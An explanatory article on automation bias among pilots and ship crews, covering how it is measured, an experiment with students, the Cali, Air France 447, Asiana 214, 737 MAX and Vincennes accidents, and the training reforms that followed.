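# Training operators to resist automation bias: what airlines and navies teach, and whether it works

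## Automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied it under that name in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the work of navigating airliners and monitoring their engines. They were interested in decision aids, such as a cockpit display that warns of an engine fire. These systems alert a person to a problem, diagnose it or recommend an action, but leave the decision to the person.

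Automated aids are right most of the time, and a crew that worked out every message from scratch would get little else done. Relying on an aid becomes dangerous when it is wrong or silent and the crew has stopped looking anywhere else. After accidents of this kind, airlines, navies and missile-defence forces changed their training to reduce deference, which means accepting an aid's output or action without an independent check.

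In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that both experts and novices show it. But a course that halved the errors would still be worth having, even if it didn't eliminate them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the same bias in people who use AI advice, including for medical diagnosis.

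### The terms, with a case for each

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automated aid did not signal it. In June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty grounded on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) explains that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose 52 minutes after departure from Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the officers did not respond to the fault because it had not alerted them.

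Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Because it is a habit, it can be present on a voyage where nothing goes wrong. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He did not confirm it by eye, and later said the console display had made this unnecessary. The radar target was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west. The officer on the next watch also had Loran-C, a second radio-navigation system that he knew was accurate in those waters, but he did not compare its position with the GPS position.

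A commission error occurs when an operator follows an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. The US Navy minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea in January 2013. Its digital chart misplaced the reef by eight nautical miles, according to KPBS's *Clues Emerge As To Why USS Guardian Ran Aground* (2013). U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013) summarises the Navy's investigation, which found that the watch team had disregarded visual cues, electronic cues and alarms for hours. GMA Network reported that the crew ignored one such cue, the flashes from a lighthouse on the reef's south islet.

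The opposite failing is disuse, which means rejecting or ignoring an aid that would have helped. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet flew into Mount Salak in West Java. According to FlightGlobal's coverage of the findings in the Indonesian NTSC's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012), the terrain warning first sounded about 38 seconds before impact, but the captain assumed a fault in the terrain database and inhibited the system. The crew might still have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after that first warning. Disuse is common in the laboratory too. McCarley notes in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people tend to disregard advice from imperfect aids even when it might help them.

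Calibrated reliance is accepting an aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The crew of a Qantas Airbus A380 came close to it in November 2010, after an engine burst near Singapore and damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. The aircraft's monitoring computer produced a long series of fault messages, each with its own procedure, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. Early on, according to FlightGlobal, they followed the engine-failure procedure and started an automated transfer of fuel between tanks. Later, unsure whether the fuel system was intact, they stopped trying to transfer fuel, according to AIN's *Report Recounts Harrowing Experience for Crew of Stricken Qantas A380* (2010). They landed safely. Calibration is a matter of rates, so one flight can only illustrate it. Measuring it requires many decisions, some with good advice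 and some with bad.

Accidents are also easy to misdiagnose. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause, too much trust in the machine, and so implies that training is the remedy when other mechanisms may be at work. The Royal Majesty case partly supports this objection. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance, but it also blamed the design of the bridge system and found that the officers did not know enough about the GPS receiver's dead-reckoning mode, in which it estimates the ship's position. A lecture on vigilance would not have given them that knowledge.

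### An experiment with 80 students

To measure how much an aid changes behaviour, a researcher needs to compare how people handle the same events with and without it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while also watching a map and four gauges. They pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and other buttons whenever a gauge's needle entered a red zone. If they did not respond to a gauge, its needle returned to normal after ten seconds.

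Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended the response. The experimenter told them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It did not announce six of them, and each was a chance for an omission error. On the other six, it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and each was a chance for a commission error.

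Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 and students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The averages by type of event show where the difference came from. Skitka reports no separate figure for the unaided students on the six events where the aid gave wrong directives, but subtracting their other scores from their total leaves about six, so they got nearly all of them right.

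| Type of event | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided students on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed, so they did better across all 100 events. In the abstract of their journal article *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state that the unaided students outperformed the others "on a monitoring task", but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

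The NASA report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but the correct figure is 59%, since they missed 2.44 out of six. The aided column of the table adds up to exactly 88.67 only with 3.56 correct responses in the second row, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), describing the published article, gives a miss rate of 41%. The 65% probably comes from the commission errors, since 3.92 out of six is 65%.

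The students who made the most commission errors also tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map (a correlation of 0.66). Students deferred to the aid even though they underrated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. This is a good reason to doubt that questionnaires about trust measure deference well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) come to a similar view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 more recent studies of people using AI advice, where they conclude that high reported trust does not show whether people accept the right advice and reject the wrong.

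The experiment was limited because its participants were students in a single session with nothing at stake, and they were told that the gauges were infallible, a certainty no pilot has. Error counts also don't show why a student followed a wrong directive. The student may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. To distinguish these cases, later experimenters recorded which readings people opened before acting and computed a verification score from 0 to 1, the share of the necessary readings that a person looked at.

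### Why fewer commission errors are not enough

Suppose a course teaches people to be warier of their aid, and afterwards they make half as many commission errors. Whether the course succeeded also depends on how they now respond to good advice.

Training could halve commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and still make overall performance worse. In a hypothetical case, an aid is right 94 times in 100, so a person who always follows it makes 6 errors. After training, the person rejects half of the wrong advice, which leaves 3 errors, but also becomes warier of the right advice and rejects 5% of it, or 4.7 cases. If each of those rejections leads to a wrong decision, the total rises to 7.7 errors.

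The general condition is simple. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong, *a* the share of wrong advice that training leads people to reject, and *b* the share of right advice that it leads them to reject. Training avoids *w* × *a* errors per decision and adds (1 − *w*) × *b*, so the total falls only if

*b* / *a* < *w* / (1 − *w*).

For an aid that is right 94% of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.064. A trainee who catches half of the wrong advice will therefore make more errors overall if they reject more than 3.2% of the right advice. If the aid is right only 80% of the time, a trainee who catches half of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice would make 14 errors per 100 decisions instead of 20, with 10 from following wrong advice and 4 from rejecting right advice. Training in scepticism can therefore more easily do harm when the aid is more accurate.

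This sum makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that all errors are equally harmful. If following wrong advice does more than about 1.6 times the damage of rejecting right advice (4.7 divided by 3), the trained person does less damage overall, and in a cockpit the two errors can differ greatly in the damage they do. The second is that rejecting good advice always ends badly. A pilot who doubts a correct warning, checks it and then acts on it has lost only seconds, which may or may not matter. This is a reason to teach people to check advice rather than to distrust it.

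An evaluation therefore has to include trials where the aid is right and trials where it is wrong, and report them separately, but many do not. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Some used a finer pair of measures, which require people to decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. A course that only made people stubborn would raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance. The method suits a radiologist reading a scan better than a pilot responding to a fire warning, who seldom has time to decide twice.

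### What an evaluation of training can detect

Trainers commonly sort evaluations into four levels, following a scheme from the late 1950s by the American educator Donald Kirkpatrick. The levels are, in order, trainees' reactions to the course, what they learned, how they behave on the job, and results for the organisation, such as fewer accidents.

Reactions reveal nothing about deference. A pilot may enjoy a course, and call it useful, without checking a single extra reading afterwards.

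Tests of learning can mislead. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down on the message alone. They then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they would have passed a written exam on automation bias. A test of learning can detect deference only if it makes people act, for instance in a simulator where the aid fails without warning. Even then, it shows only how they act when they know an examiner is present.

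Less deference to automation would show most directly in behaviour on the job. An observer on a ship's bridge can count how often the officers compare the GPS position with a radar bearing or a landmark, before a course and again some months after it. The observer will rarely see a wrong decision, because aids in service seldom fail during an observation. Observation at work therefore provides good evidence of more checking, but an evaluator who also wants to know whether errors have fallen has to add simulator sessions with planted failures.

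Results matter most but are the hardest to interpret. Groundings and crashes are rare, and an organisation that has just had one usually changes its equipment, procedures and staffing along with its training, so a fall in accidents cannot be credited to the course alone. Better manual skill can also improve the accident record without any change in deference to automation. A crew that has practised flying by hand may recover well from an automation failure even if it is just as slow to notice the failure as before.

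## Airline accidents and the training that followed

Airlines developed much of their current automation training in response to a small number of crashes. Some of the crews deferred to the automation, while others misread its mode, had too little practice flying by hand, or had a badly designed system. Training that addresses one of these problems may not help with the others, so the investigators' findings in each case matter.

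### Cali, 1995

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people aboard. The 757 was one of the first airliners with a flight management system (FMS), a computer that stores the route, draws it as a magenta line on a map display and can steer the aircraft along it.

Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, reconstructed the flight in its *Cali Accident Report* (1996). The captain misunderstood a clearance and told the flight management system (FMS) to fly direct to Cali. The software then removed every point between the aircraft and Cali from the map, including Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach began. The crew also accepted an offer to land on a different runway, which left them too little time to prepare. They wanted to head for a beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled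 "R" but the FMS database listed only under its full name. When one of them typed R, the FMS listed 12 beacons, nearest first. The pilot chose the top one, Romeo, which was near Bogotá, about 132 miles from Cali.

The aircraft turned east towards the mountains and kept descending. The pilots turned back about a minute later, but by then high ground lay between them and the runway. The crew had executed the new course without verifying its coordinates or getting both pilots' approval, although American's rules required both steps.

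The FMS worked as designed throughout. The crew made a keyboard error, let the aircraft follow a course neither of them had checked, and relied almost entirely on the map display to work out where they were. Two of the four contributing factors in the report were design problems. The software dropped the intermediate points, and names on the chart did not match those in the FMS. The other two were the crew's haste and their failure to retract the speedbrakes while trying to climb away.

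Earlier training may have made things worse. Airlines had taught pilots that a flight management system either works or fails completely, so a captain whose display still worked would assume he had mistyped and keep trying. The investigators thought this captain probably did so.

American had already taught its pilots about this kind of accident. In 1992 a Thai Airways crew flew into a mountain near Kathmandu while both pilots were busy with the FMS. American used that crash in a recent training session that well over 95% of its pilots attended. It had also begun telling pilots to return to their charts and partly or completely disengage the FMS when it added to their confusion. The investigators thought the Cali pilots had probably received this training. They concluded that "merely informing crews of the hazards of over reliance on automation" was insufficient.

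The crash also prompted a requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft, according to *Boeing 757-223*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident.

### Air France 447, 2009

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) describes what the French investigators, the BEA, found. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell.

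Neither copilot of Air France Flight 447 called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash* reports that the BEA attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and emotional shock, amplified by the lack of high-altitude training.

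On this account the main fault was a lack of skill. The autopilot had just switched itself off, so the crew could hardly have been deferring to it. A second reading is that the pilot deferred to the flight director, a pair of bars on his display that show how to pitch and bank to follow the selected path. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) raises the possibility that the bars indicated nose-up and that the pilot followed them. If so, he made a commission error, since the stall warning contradicted the bars. No recorder captures where a pilot is looking, so it is hard to tell which reading is right. The first calls for practice at high-altitude handling, and the second for a habit of switching the flight director off when its source data are suspect.

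### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The NTSB's 2014 report describes a visual approach in good weather by a captain who was still learning to fly the 777, with an instructor beside him. The aircraft was too high, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that unexpectedly began a climb towards the altitude the crew had set for an abandoned landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. Together, these actions stopped the autothrottle from holding the chosen speed, but the captain thought it was still doing so. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and the crew began to abandon the landing only seconds before impact.

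The captain of Asiana 214 confused the automation's modes and misjudged what the autothrottle would do. He and the instructor then deferred to the automation and didn't watch the airspeed closely enough to notice the mistake. The NTSB listed reliance on automation among the likely reasons for the poor monitoring, along with fatigue, workload and the expectation that all was well. It also criticised Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training for describing the system inadequately. A committee that advises the FAA on airline training later cited Asiana 214, Air France 447 and the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo as examples of every kind of monitoring failure.

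### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Java on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor. When that sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading soon after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

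The Lion Air captain countered MCAS's nose-down commands more than 20 times with the electric trim switches, which move the tail, before handing control to the first officer, who countered them less effectively. Indonesia's NTSC found that neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had covered MCAS. Boeing had warned airlines about the problem before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew cut off power to the electric trim as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

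In the two 737 MAX crashes, the main fault was design. Both crews fought the automation from the start, so training them to trust it less would not have helped. They needed to know that MCAS existed and to have practised switching it off. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they indicate a stall. Before the crashes, pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737 had needed only a computer course. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required pilots to complete simulator exercises that included a runaway tail trim and use of the hand wheel.

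### "Children of the Magenta"

American Airlines gave the best-known lesson on automation dependency in April 1997, 16 months after the Cali crash. Air Facts Journal's *Stepping down in automation* (2020) recounts that in 1996 the airline asked Captain Warren Vanderburgh to investigate accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. His group attributed 68% of the cases it analysed to mismanaged automation. He presented the results in a class in Dallas called "Children of the Magenta Line", after the colour of the route on the map display, and a video of it still circulates.

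Vanderburgh described three levels of automation. At the lowest, the pilot flies by hand. At the middle level, the pilot gives the autopilot short-term instructions, such as a heading or a rate of descent. At the highest, the FMS commands the autopilot, for hours if needed. His rule was that when things go wrong or get complicated, the pilot should step down a level. If air traffic control changes the route during a descent, the pilot should select a heading and vertical speed before typing in the new route. If the runway changes late, with the airport in sight, the pilot should go straight to hand flying. Deener's version for low altitude, in *Magenta line*, is that a pilot who is asking "What's it doing now?" should disconnect the automation, stabilise the flight path and troubleshoot afterwards.

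The rule should reduce deference by making it easier to stop using the FMS. Reprogramming under pressure is slow and occupies both pilots, while a heading selector has one function and works immediately. Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems pilots reported in overriding automated systems came from reprogramming them rather than from taking manual control. So Vanderburgh was addressing a common problem. Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA* also describes reprogramming computers in a hurry as the class's particular concern.

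A pilot steps down only after realising that something is wrong, so the rule trains the decision to take over but does little to create doubt in the first place. The *Cali Accident Report* had already argued that pilots who have lost track of their situation cannot be expected to recognise that they have. The Cali captain was confused but attributed his confusion to a typing problem, while the Asiana captain was wrongly sure about his speed.

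Using less automation also has risks. Deener gives the example of a private pilot, trained to fly by sight, who accidentally flies into cloud. Switching on the autopilot may be safer for that pilot.

### The CAA's 2004 paper

Seven years after Vanderburgh's class, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published a wider review of the problem, *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004). Simon Wood, of Cranfield University, concluded that dependence on automation leads crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly. Regulators could treat this as a warning, but the evidence was thin. Wood called the study brief and preliminary. He relied on earlier research and interviews with trainers and inspectors, and had not yet classified the 147 pages of incident reports he had pulled from the CAA's database. In his executive summary, he wrote more cautiously that dependence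 "could lead" to such acceptance.

On Wood's account, some of what looks like excessive trust in automation is ignorance of how it behaves. He distinguished declarative knowledge (knowing how a system works) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to use it). Pilots learned manual flying by doing it, and examiners tested it against exact tolerances, but they learned automation largely as facts for a multiple-choice exam. Instructors often told trainees not to worry about the complicated parts because they would pick them up on the line. Examiners had to assess control of the flight path through the autopilot and FMS only once every three years, with no stated standard of competence. Pilots with this background couldn't reliably predict what the automation would do next, and without a prediction they had nothing to compare with what the aircraft did.

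Wood also found incidents in which pilots relied too little on automation. When the aircraft exceeded its speed limit in turbulence, some crews disconnected the autopilot completely and controlled the speed by raising or lowering the nose. They then strayed from their assigned altitude, which is dangerous in busy airspace. He thought that crews who understood the automation better would probably not have needed to fly by hand. Underusing automation in this way is called disuse, and a course that taught only "when in doubt, disconnect" could make it more common.

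### Flight path management

Regulators have since tried to move pilots' attention from the automation to the aircraft's path. The main US document is the FAA's *Flightpath Management*, an advisory circular dated 21 November 2022 that the FAA lists as active. It defines flightpath management as planning, carrying out and checking the guidance and control of an aircraft's trajectory and energy (its combination of speed, height and thrust). This includes manual flying, managing automated systems, monitoring and energy management. Each pilot must know the current and desired flight paths at all times and be able to fly the desired one by hand.

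The FAA warns that policies dealing only with the use of automation can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the automated system. Training pilots to have a path in mind and keep comparing the aircraft with it teaches them to check the automation instead of deferring to it. They can then notice an error even when every display appears normal. At Cali, that would have meant asking whether the aircraft should be heading east, whatever the FMS showed.

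The circular also departs from Vanderburgh's three levels. The FAA accepts that levels are useful for communication but finds strict ones hard to apply, since pilots can switch the autopilot, autothrottle, flight director and FMS on and off separately. It advises airlines not to define levels rigidly, except for everything on and everything off. Asiana 214 illustrates the difficulty. The captain stepped down a level by disconnecting the autopilot, but he misunderstood how the remaining mixture of systems would behave.

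The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides flight path management into two competencies, control through automation and control by hand. Examiners grade pilots on each under evidence-based training, which airlines can adopt in place of the traditional programme of repeated set manoeuvres. This partly achieves what Wood wanted, since examiners are expected to assess a pilot's skill with the automation by watching the pilot use it.

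The FAA circular is guidance, and an airline may comply with the regulations in other ways. The binding US requirements are in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs the major airlines. These requirements cover manual flying, monitoring and recovery from loss of control.

### Flying by hand

When the CAA commissioned Wood's paper, it said that the more out of practice pilots become, the less inclined they are to disconnect the autopilot. The case for manual practice as a remedy for deference rests on this link. Pilots who doubt their own flying have a reason to leave the autopilot engaged even when they suspect it is wrong. Practice should make taking over less daunting, and so make pilots more likely to act on their suspicion. Practice trains the skill to take over, so it affects deference only indirectly.

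Both regulators began by encouraging pilots to practise flying by hand. In a 2013 safety bulletin, EASA recommended manual exercises in every pilot's recurrent training and hand flying on ordinary flights where conditions allowed (Leonidov, 2025, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*). The FAA issued an alert on the subject the same year and updated it in 2017 (Informa Markets, *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation*). In its more detailed 2022 circular, the FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and to practise with different combinations of systems, including with everything off. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

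Switching off the flight director matters because a pilot who hand-flies with it on is still following the computer's instructions. If the Air France copilot did follow false pitch commands, more hand-flying practice with the flight director on would have strengthened the habit of following them.

US regulations require airline pilots to fly these exercises by hand in training:

| Exercise | Where the rule is | What the pilot has to deal with |
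|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | Section 121.423 | Handling close to the stall |
| Loss of reliable airspeed | Section 121.423 | Instruments that give false readings |
| Instrument departure and arrival | Section 121.423 | Navigating without the autopilot |
| Recovery from an upset | Section 121.423 | An extreme attitude or speed |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | Section 121.423 | Handling close to the ground |
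| Stall prevention and recovery | Appendix E | A stall or the approach to one |
| Take-off with an engine failure | Appendices E and F | Uneven thrust |
| Instrument landing with an engine failure | Appendices E and F | Uneven thrust on a precise path |
| Take-off to cruise, and descent to landing | Section 121.423, appendices E and F | Ordinary flying without the autopilot |

Of the nine exercises, only the loss of reliable airspeed begins with the aircraft giving the pilot false information, and it directly addresses what happened on Air France 447. The other eight start from a known condition and test how well the pilot handles it. None of the nine resembles the Cali accident, in which the automation worked correctly but flew the aircraft toward the wrong place.

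The required practice is also infrequent. Leonidov points out that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic require proficiency checks about once a year and set no shorter interval for manual flying. A pilot can pass a brief hand-flown segment each year and fly very little by hand in between.

### Monitoring, callouts and cross-checks

Training in monitoring addresses deference most directly, because it teaches pilots to make the independent check that a deferring pilot leaves out. Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA adopted the term "pilot monitoring", which describes the job of checking the flight path, the automation and the other pilot. It expanded its advice in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). Section 121.544 of the regulations now requires the pilot who is at the controls but not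 flying to carry out monitoring duties, and airlines have to set procedures and train pilots for them.

The 2022 circular turns this into habits that an instructor can observe. After selecting a new autopilot mode, the pilot reads the display that shows which mode has engaged, because it may not be the one selected. The pilot monitoring calls out any deviation, for instance "One dot high" when the aircraft is slightly above the approach path, and the pilot flying answers "correcting". Under what airlines call the two-challenge rule, if two such challenges get no response, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around" and takes over. The rule gives a junior pilot a fixed point at which to intervene, so they don't have to decide in the moment whether to correct a captain.

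A callout helps reduce deference to automation because it is hard to read a display aloud without looking at it. But a cross-check needs independent sources. Wood describes a crew approaching Addis Ababa whose radio beacon and FMS both showed the aircraft on course, while a second, older beacon did not. The crew believed the two that matched. The first beacon was wrong, and the FMS was using it to calculate the aircraft's position, so the FMS reading did not independently confirm the beacon's. The aircraft was between 4.5 and 7.7 nautical miles off track, and the ground proximity warning sounded.

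The FAA recommends reasonableness checks for errors of that kind, in which the pilot compares a computer's input or output with a rule of thumb and investigates if it is far off. The reason given in its circular is that automated systems are "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong", which comes close to a definition of calibrated reliance. The checks work best against gross errors. In another of Wood's cases, someone had entered the take-off weight of an Airbus A340-600 as 240 tonnes instead of 340. The pilots read the figures back carefully and cross-checked them but missed the error, which a relief pilot spotted. The pilots who missed it also flew the smaller A340-300, for which the resulting speeds were normal, so a rule-of-thumb check might well have missed the error too.

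Procedures can also interfere with monitoring. One airline required an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet, when pilots were likely to be given new altitudes and radio frequencies. The announcement took one pilot's attention off the flight path, and the airline dropped the requirement after reviewing its procedures.

### Surprise failures and upset recovery

The FAA warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure real skill, since a pilot who knows that the autopilot is about to fail will not defer to it. It recommends unexpected exercises, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without flight directors, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. It also wants training to include partial failures, faulty sensors and situations that no checklist covers. Practicing partial failures corrects the idea, which the Cali pilots had learned, that the flight management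 system either works or fails completely.

Surprise failures in training should reduce pilots' deference to automation in two ways. They teach pilots that a system can be wrong while it appears to be working, and they give pilots practice at diagnosing a fault and taking over while startled. They teach the first lesson only if the fault is hard to see. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud alarm, as on Air France 447, tests only how pilots respond.

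Upset prevention and recovery training teaches pilots to avoid extreme attitudes and stalls, and to get out of them. It has been mandatory in type-rating and recurrent training since 2019, according to Leonidov. The prevention part includes a form of monitoring, in which pilots notice that speed or attitude is drifting. Pilots use the recovery part after any deference to automation has already led to an upset. Recovery training could have saved Air France 447, but it would not have helped the crew at Cali, whose aircraft was under control until it hit the mountain.

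This training can also contribute to accidents. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 crashed after its tail fin broke off over New York. The NTSB found that the first officer's excessive rudder inputs had caused the break, and listed elements of the airline's upset training among the contributing factors.

The FAA also gives an example in which the pilot rightly decides not to interfere with the automation. The aircraft is sinking slightly below its path and losing speed when the wind-shear warning sounds and the flight guidance switches to its escape commands. Including such cases in training, and scoring pilots on them, guards against teaching crews to disconnect everything. Simulator studies and audits of airline operations have since tested parts of this training.

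### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports can often establish a plausible chain of causes. At Cali, investigators traced a fatal turn to a single letter and a database convention, but parts of that chain were inference. The flight recorder did not store the pilots' entries into the FMS, so Aeronautica Civil could not determine which of them had selected Romeo, and it recommended that the FAA look into recording such inputs.

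Accident reports contain much less information about how often the same behaviour does no harm. The Cali captain had flown there 13 times before without incident, and nobody knows how many unverified entries he or his colleagues had made without consequence. In a sample cited in the FAA circular, pilots failed to notice 44% of errors in entering data or using automated systems. Very few flights crash, so most unnoticed errors must end harmlessly.

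Vanderburgh's 68% has the same gap, since his group looked only at flights on which something had gone wrong. If crews mismanaged the automation on 10% of uneventful flights, mismanagement would make an accident, incident or violation about 19 times as likely. If they did so on 50% of uneventful flights, it would make one about twice as likely, and at 68% it would add no risk. Vanderburgh's figure is compatible with any of these rates. Reducing deference would be a high priority for trainers if the rate were 10%, and a much lower one if it were 50%.

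Leonidov counts 73 cases of loss of control in airline flying between 2010 and 2024 and attributes 41 of them, or 56%, partly to deficient manual skill. But his category includes delayed recognition of the aircraft's state, which is a failure of monitoring. It would include a pilot who flew well but checked the speed too late, so the count may overstate the case for more hand flying.

It is even harder to know whether training would have changed the outcome. The crew at Cali had probably received the relevant lesson but still crashed. That is evidence against relying on a briefing, but it comes from only one crew. Accident reports don't include pilots who remembered the Thai accident, went back to their charts and landed normally. In its report on Asiana 214, the NTSB could say only that the captain may have noticed the falling speed and added power if the airline had encouraged more hand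 flying.

Investigators can also disagree after looking at the same evidence. Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and the BEA also thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The Ethiopian account supports putting further safety spending into design, whereas the NTSB's supports putting at least some of it into training.

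Comparisons with flights that survived the same failure provide limited evidence about training. The BEA reviewed other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise without crashing. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, though, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of the extra pilot. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the NTSB, observed that the automation problems the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 remained unresolved despite numerous accident investigations.

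## Naval and missile-defence accidents and the training that followed

Crews of warships and missile batteries have a reason to defer to automation that airline pilots lack, because an enemy may hit them while they check its output. The US Navy and the US Army changed their training after accidents with highly automated systems. In some, the crews trusted the system too much, and in others they ignored it or did not know how to operate it.

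### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar, combines the tracks on the crew's displays and guides missiles to their targets.

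Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire, and throughout they were also fighting Iranian gunboats at high speed with one of the ship's guns out of action.

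The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. Warships send out a radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator on Vincennes received a military code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced the contact as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set his equipment to receive replies from around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and it stayed set to that area as the airliner flew away. The reply may have come from a fighter on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre disputed the label.

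Shortly before the captain fired, the sailor serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing, and his own console would have shown him this. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking his own console. He testified that he had known the people reporting to him to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. The captain's large display was set to the gunboats, and it could not show altitude in real time anyway.

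The crew misjudged the altitude because they accepted a colleague's word over the correct data on the Aegis display, so their error was not deference to automation. Training them to distrust Aegis could only have made this worse. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once the coordinator was convinced he was watching an attack, he may have rejected whatever did not fit.

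The misread IFF code is closer to automation bias, because the operator accepted an instrument's reading without question. The ship's main radar system was picking up only a code that civil aircraft also use. But he had set the equipment wrongly himself, so he needed to understand its settings, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty needed to understand dead reckoning.

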